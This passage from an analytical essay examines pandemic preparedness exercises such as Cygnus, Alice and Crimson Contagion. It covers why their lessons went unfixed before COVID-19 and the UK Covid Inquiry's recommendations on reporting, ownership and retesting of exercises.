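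The count of eight completed lessons may be too high. Officials marked the lessons on triage and hospital capacity "complete" after writing two internal briefing papers, although the NHS was still developing guidance for its staff and planned to publish it only when a pandemic came. They marked another lesson complete partly because the meetings it called for were taking place during COVID-19. A checklist existed to help businesses cope with staff absence, but the government had paused work on sharing it with them.

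A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board of senior officials had been responsible for the work since March 2017, with a deadline of early 2018. By August 2017 the head of the government's emergency planning secretariat had warned that the programme lacked resources. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy with Brexit. The programme had already missed its first deadline by then, and the Inquiry concludes that it would have finished late even without Brexit, which several witnesses blamed for the delays.

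In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed to consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at more radical ways to control transmission. The board's work plan two months later included none of these.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held two tabletop exercises and a seminar leading up to Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of H7N9 bird flu out of China, and doctors detect the first American case in Chicago. The four-day exercise began at the point in the scenario 47 days after that detection, with forecasts of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) counts 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments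 and regional coalitions, and 87 hospitals among the participants. They activated more than 35 operations centres.

Participants disagreed about who was in charge. A 2016 presidential directive allowed HHS to lead the response to a pandemic but gave it no means to assign tasks to other departments or pay for their help. A 2003 directive gave the leading role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA. Some officials thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led on health and FEMA led on the rest. The exercise followed the second interpretation, and the states could not tell which agency to report to.

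Several states asked federal agencies for information and never received an answer, even after the organisers intervened. HHS and FEMA used separate computer systems, so staff had to copy requests from one into the other by hand and copy the replies back. On the second day, FEMA sent the White House National Security Council its own briefing, which differed from the one HHS had sent the day before.

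Before the functional exercise, senior officials had twice agreed that HHS would take charge of these briefings, first in a 90-minute tabletop exercise and then in the seminar. If HHS had stopped there, it would have recorded the matter as settled. The functional exercise showed that FEMA's staff would carry on as they did in a hurricane, using their usual template and mailing list.

Access to FEMA's disaster fund also depended on a presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, and participants weren't sure whether a pandemic qualified. The Act was ambiguous because it defines an "emergency" broadly but doesn't mention influenza pandemics in its definition of a "major disaster." HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely, but President Trump issued one in March 2020.

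HHS also recommended a new rule requiring states to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention immediately when they moved from normal operations to "crisis standards of care", their arrangements for treating patients when resources run short. Some participants had no such arrangements. Each state would also decide for itself when to make that move, so two states with equally full hospitals could report weeks apart.

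The other recommendations included a $10 billion contingency fund for vaccines and supplies, clearer federal plans, a single briefing for the White House and a way for states to track their requests. The recommendations on leadership and reporting assign tasks to agencies but set no deadlines. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. But the official who directed the exercise signed his introduction to the report on 9 December 2019, weeks before COVID-19 reached the United States. HHS estimated that Congress could take two months just to provide emergency money after a request, so Congress could hardly have passed a new law or created a fund in that time. Britain's three years of delay are much stronger evidence of a failure to act.

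### Missed, ignored or the wrong disease

When a failure follows an exercise, the exercise may not have revealed the problem, people may not have acted on what it revealed, or its scenario may have directed attention to the wrong threat. Better exercises would address missed problems and misdirected attention, but not inaction.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held eight months before Cygnus, simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a severe disease caused by a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, which the health department never assigned to anyone. They included a plan to expand testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation at home.

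| Weakness in 2020 | What officials had learned beforehand | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity in social care | Cygnus identified it, and the work was unfinished | Found, but not fixed |
| No plan to quarantine large numbers of people | Alice called for work on quarantine, and the department did not complete it | Found, but not fixed |
| No practice in lockdowns or mass contact tracing | No British exercise had covered them | Missed |
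| An early response based on an influenza plan | The national strategy and Cygnus were both about influenza | Wrong case |

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion both began after the hardest early decisions had been made. In Crimson Contagion, HHS had already declared a public health emergency and WHO had declared a pandemic, so participants did not have to decide when a few unusual cases became an emergency or whether quick action could still contain them. The British government said in 2020 that Cygnus was not designed to identify how to prevent widespread transmission. RAND's European exercises on AI had a similar gap because they began with ministers already meeting.

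Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, supports the "wrong case" explanation. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, she regretted the reliance on a blueprint for influenza and thought it had left the government less prepared. The choice of disease clearly mattered for some of the work, since two of the 22 Cygnus lessons were about supplying influenza antivirals, which do not work against a coronavirus.

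The focus on influenza doesn't explain why the work on social care was left unfinished, though, because care homes need staff and protective equipment in either kind of pandemic. It also didn't stop ministers from asking for other scenarios in February 2017. The Inquiry makes the more precise criticism that nobody considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked what would happen if a new disease like the one in Alice spread as widely as the one in Cygnus. The organisers could have tested this with a structured variant of Cygnus that kept the number of patients but removed the antivirals.

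The explanations also overlap. Even if the department had completed every action from Alice, Britain might still have had a testing system suited only to an outbreak of 50 patients. Public Health England regarded a few hundred cases of such a disease as "large scale" and never planned to run mass testing. The Inquiry believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" in 2020 with a better system of exercises and proper follow-up. This is reasonable, but nobody can measure how much difference these changes would have made.

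### Did the exercises improve the real response?

The draft bill is the strongest evidence that Cygnus helped. The exercise revealed a need for emergency powers, officials then drafted legislation, and Parliament passed a law based on that draft when the pandemic came. Each step is documented. This record shows that the exercise led to a usable draft, but not that the resulting law saved lives.

An earlier exercise may also have led to a lasting improvement. In March 2015, four English hospitals tested how they would handle Ebola. They were confident that they could treat one patient but reported serious problems with treating several at once. Shortly afterwards, the health service set up a programme with specialist units for highly infectious diseases, which the Inquiry calls a notable success for small outbreaks. However, an NHS England witness said the main reason for the programme was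 the continuing threat of airborne diseases, so the exercise was probably only one influence.

South Korea and Taiwan did much better at first against COVID-19, and both had built up their testing and quarantine after earlier outbreaks. This supports acting on lessons quickly, but it is weak evidence about exercises, because both had learned from real epidemics.

Comparing organisations that took part with similar ones that did not would give better evidence. Cygnus allows this comparison, since only eight of 42 local resilience forums participated. Suppose that seven of the eight met some target in 2020, such as opening extra care beds within a month, and that half of the other 34 did. If the exercise had made no difference, chance alone would still produce a lead at least that large for the participants about 6% of the time. The groups may also have differed from the start. Six of the eight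 had exercised their influenza plans since 2014, so the participants may have been keener on preparing and better run before Cygnus.

The two after-action reports can't answer the question because they rely mainly on observers' notes and participants' feedback from the exercises. Public Health England tried one outside check during Cygnus, showing members of the public four mock news articles based on the participants' messages and asking how far they trusted them. Organisers could use such tests more often, since they measure more than the participants' own confidence.

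### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that reassure people without preparing them "fantasy documents". The criticism also applies to exercises if an organisation can point to a large exercise and a thick report as proof that it is ready.

The Inquiry concluded that reports had "become an end in themselves" and that governments had created processes for solving problems instead of solving them. Matt Hancock learned about Cygnus and the Readiness Board when he became health secretary in 2018. He told the Inquiry, "I found that reassuring," because the work seemed to be organised, resourced and under control, but the board stopped meeting within a few months.

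But Hancock took comfort from the board that was supposed to fix the problems, not from Cygnus itself, whose conclusion reassured no one who read it. The exercise also gave officials a specific list of faults, and the Inquiry needed that list to show how many they had left unfixed. The Inquiry's answer to the criticism is that exercises are costly, distract busy officials and may simulate the wrong emergency, but are still worth holding if governments act on the results.

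Exercises can also build working relationships that a written plan can't. During Crimson Contagion, HHS and FEMA leaders met to outline how they would work together when FEMA wasn't in charge. But experience can be lost when staff leave. In the 2016 Cygnus exercise, participants relied on colleagues' memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and many of those colleagues were leaving.

### Owners, deadlines and retests

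The Inquiry recommends that British governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, with a named body responsible for each step. It also recommends that they hold a nationwide pandemic exercise at least every three years, keep all the reports in one archive, and have outside experts challenge the design of the exercises, partly so that somebody asks "what if" questions.

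Actions probably need a named owner, since nobody took charge of those from Alice and several were not done. But the Cygnus programme had owners for its lessons, a deadline and a supervising board, and most of the lessons were still incomplete in 2020. The board had an outline work plan by April 2017, about six months after the exercise, so the proposed deadline for an action plan would have changed little by itself.

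Publishing the reports would have changed more. Public Health England finished its report on Cygnus in July 2017, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained it only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. The association did not hear of Alice until 2022. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, told the Inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine would have changed local planning. He was speaking with hindsight, but councils could hardly have prepared for problems they had not been told about.

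A retest that only finds the same faults again is weak evidence of progress. Exercise Shipshape, held after the first British case of SARS in 2003, raised the issues of contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy for care homes. Several of these came up again in 2016. A retest would be more useful if the organisers repeated the part that had failed and published both results. Areas that an exercise leaves out need exercises of their own. For example, NHS England sponsored Exercise Pica in 2018 to look at primary care, which Cygnus had not covered.

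Ministers have no regulator to supervise them more closely after a poor exercise, as American nuclear plants do after poor drill scores. The Inquiry therefore wants each government to report to its legislature at least every three years on which recommendations it has accepted, when it will carry them out and what progress it has made.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, published its recommendations on 18 July 2024 and publicly gave the four governments six months to respond. According to the Inquiry's *About this module*, she gave an update on 17 January 2025 after receiving their responses. The governments responded on time, which is easier than building the missing capacity.
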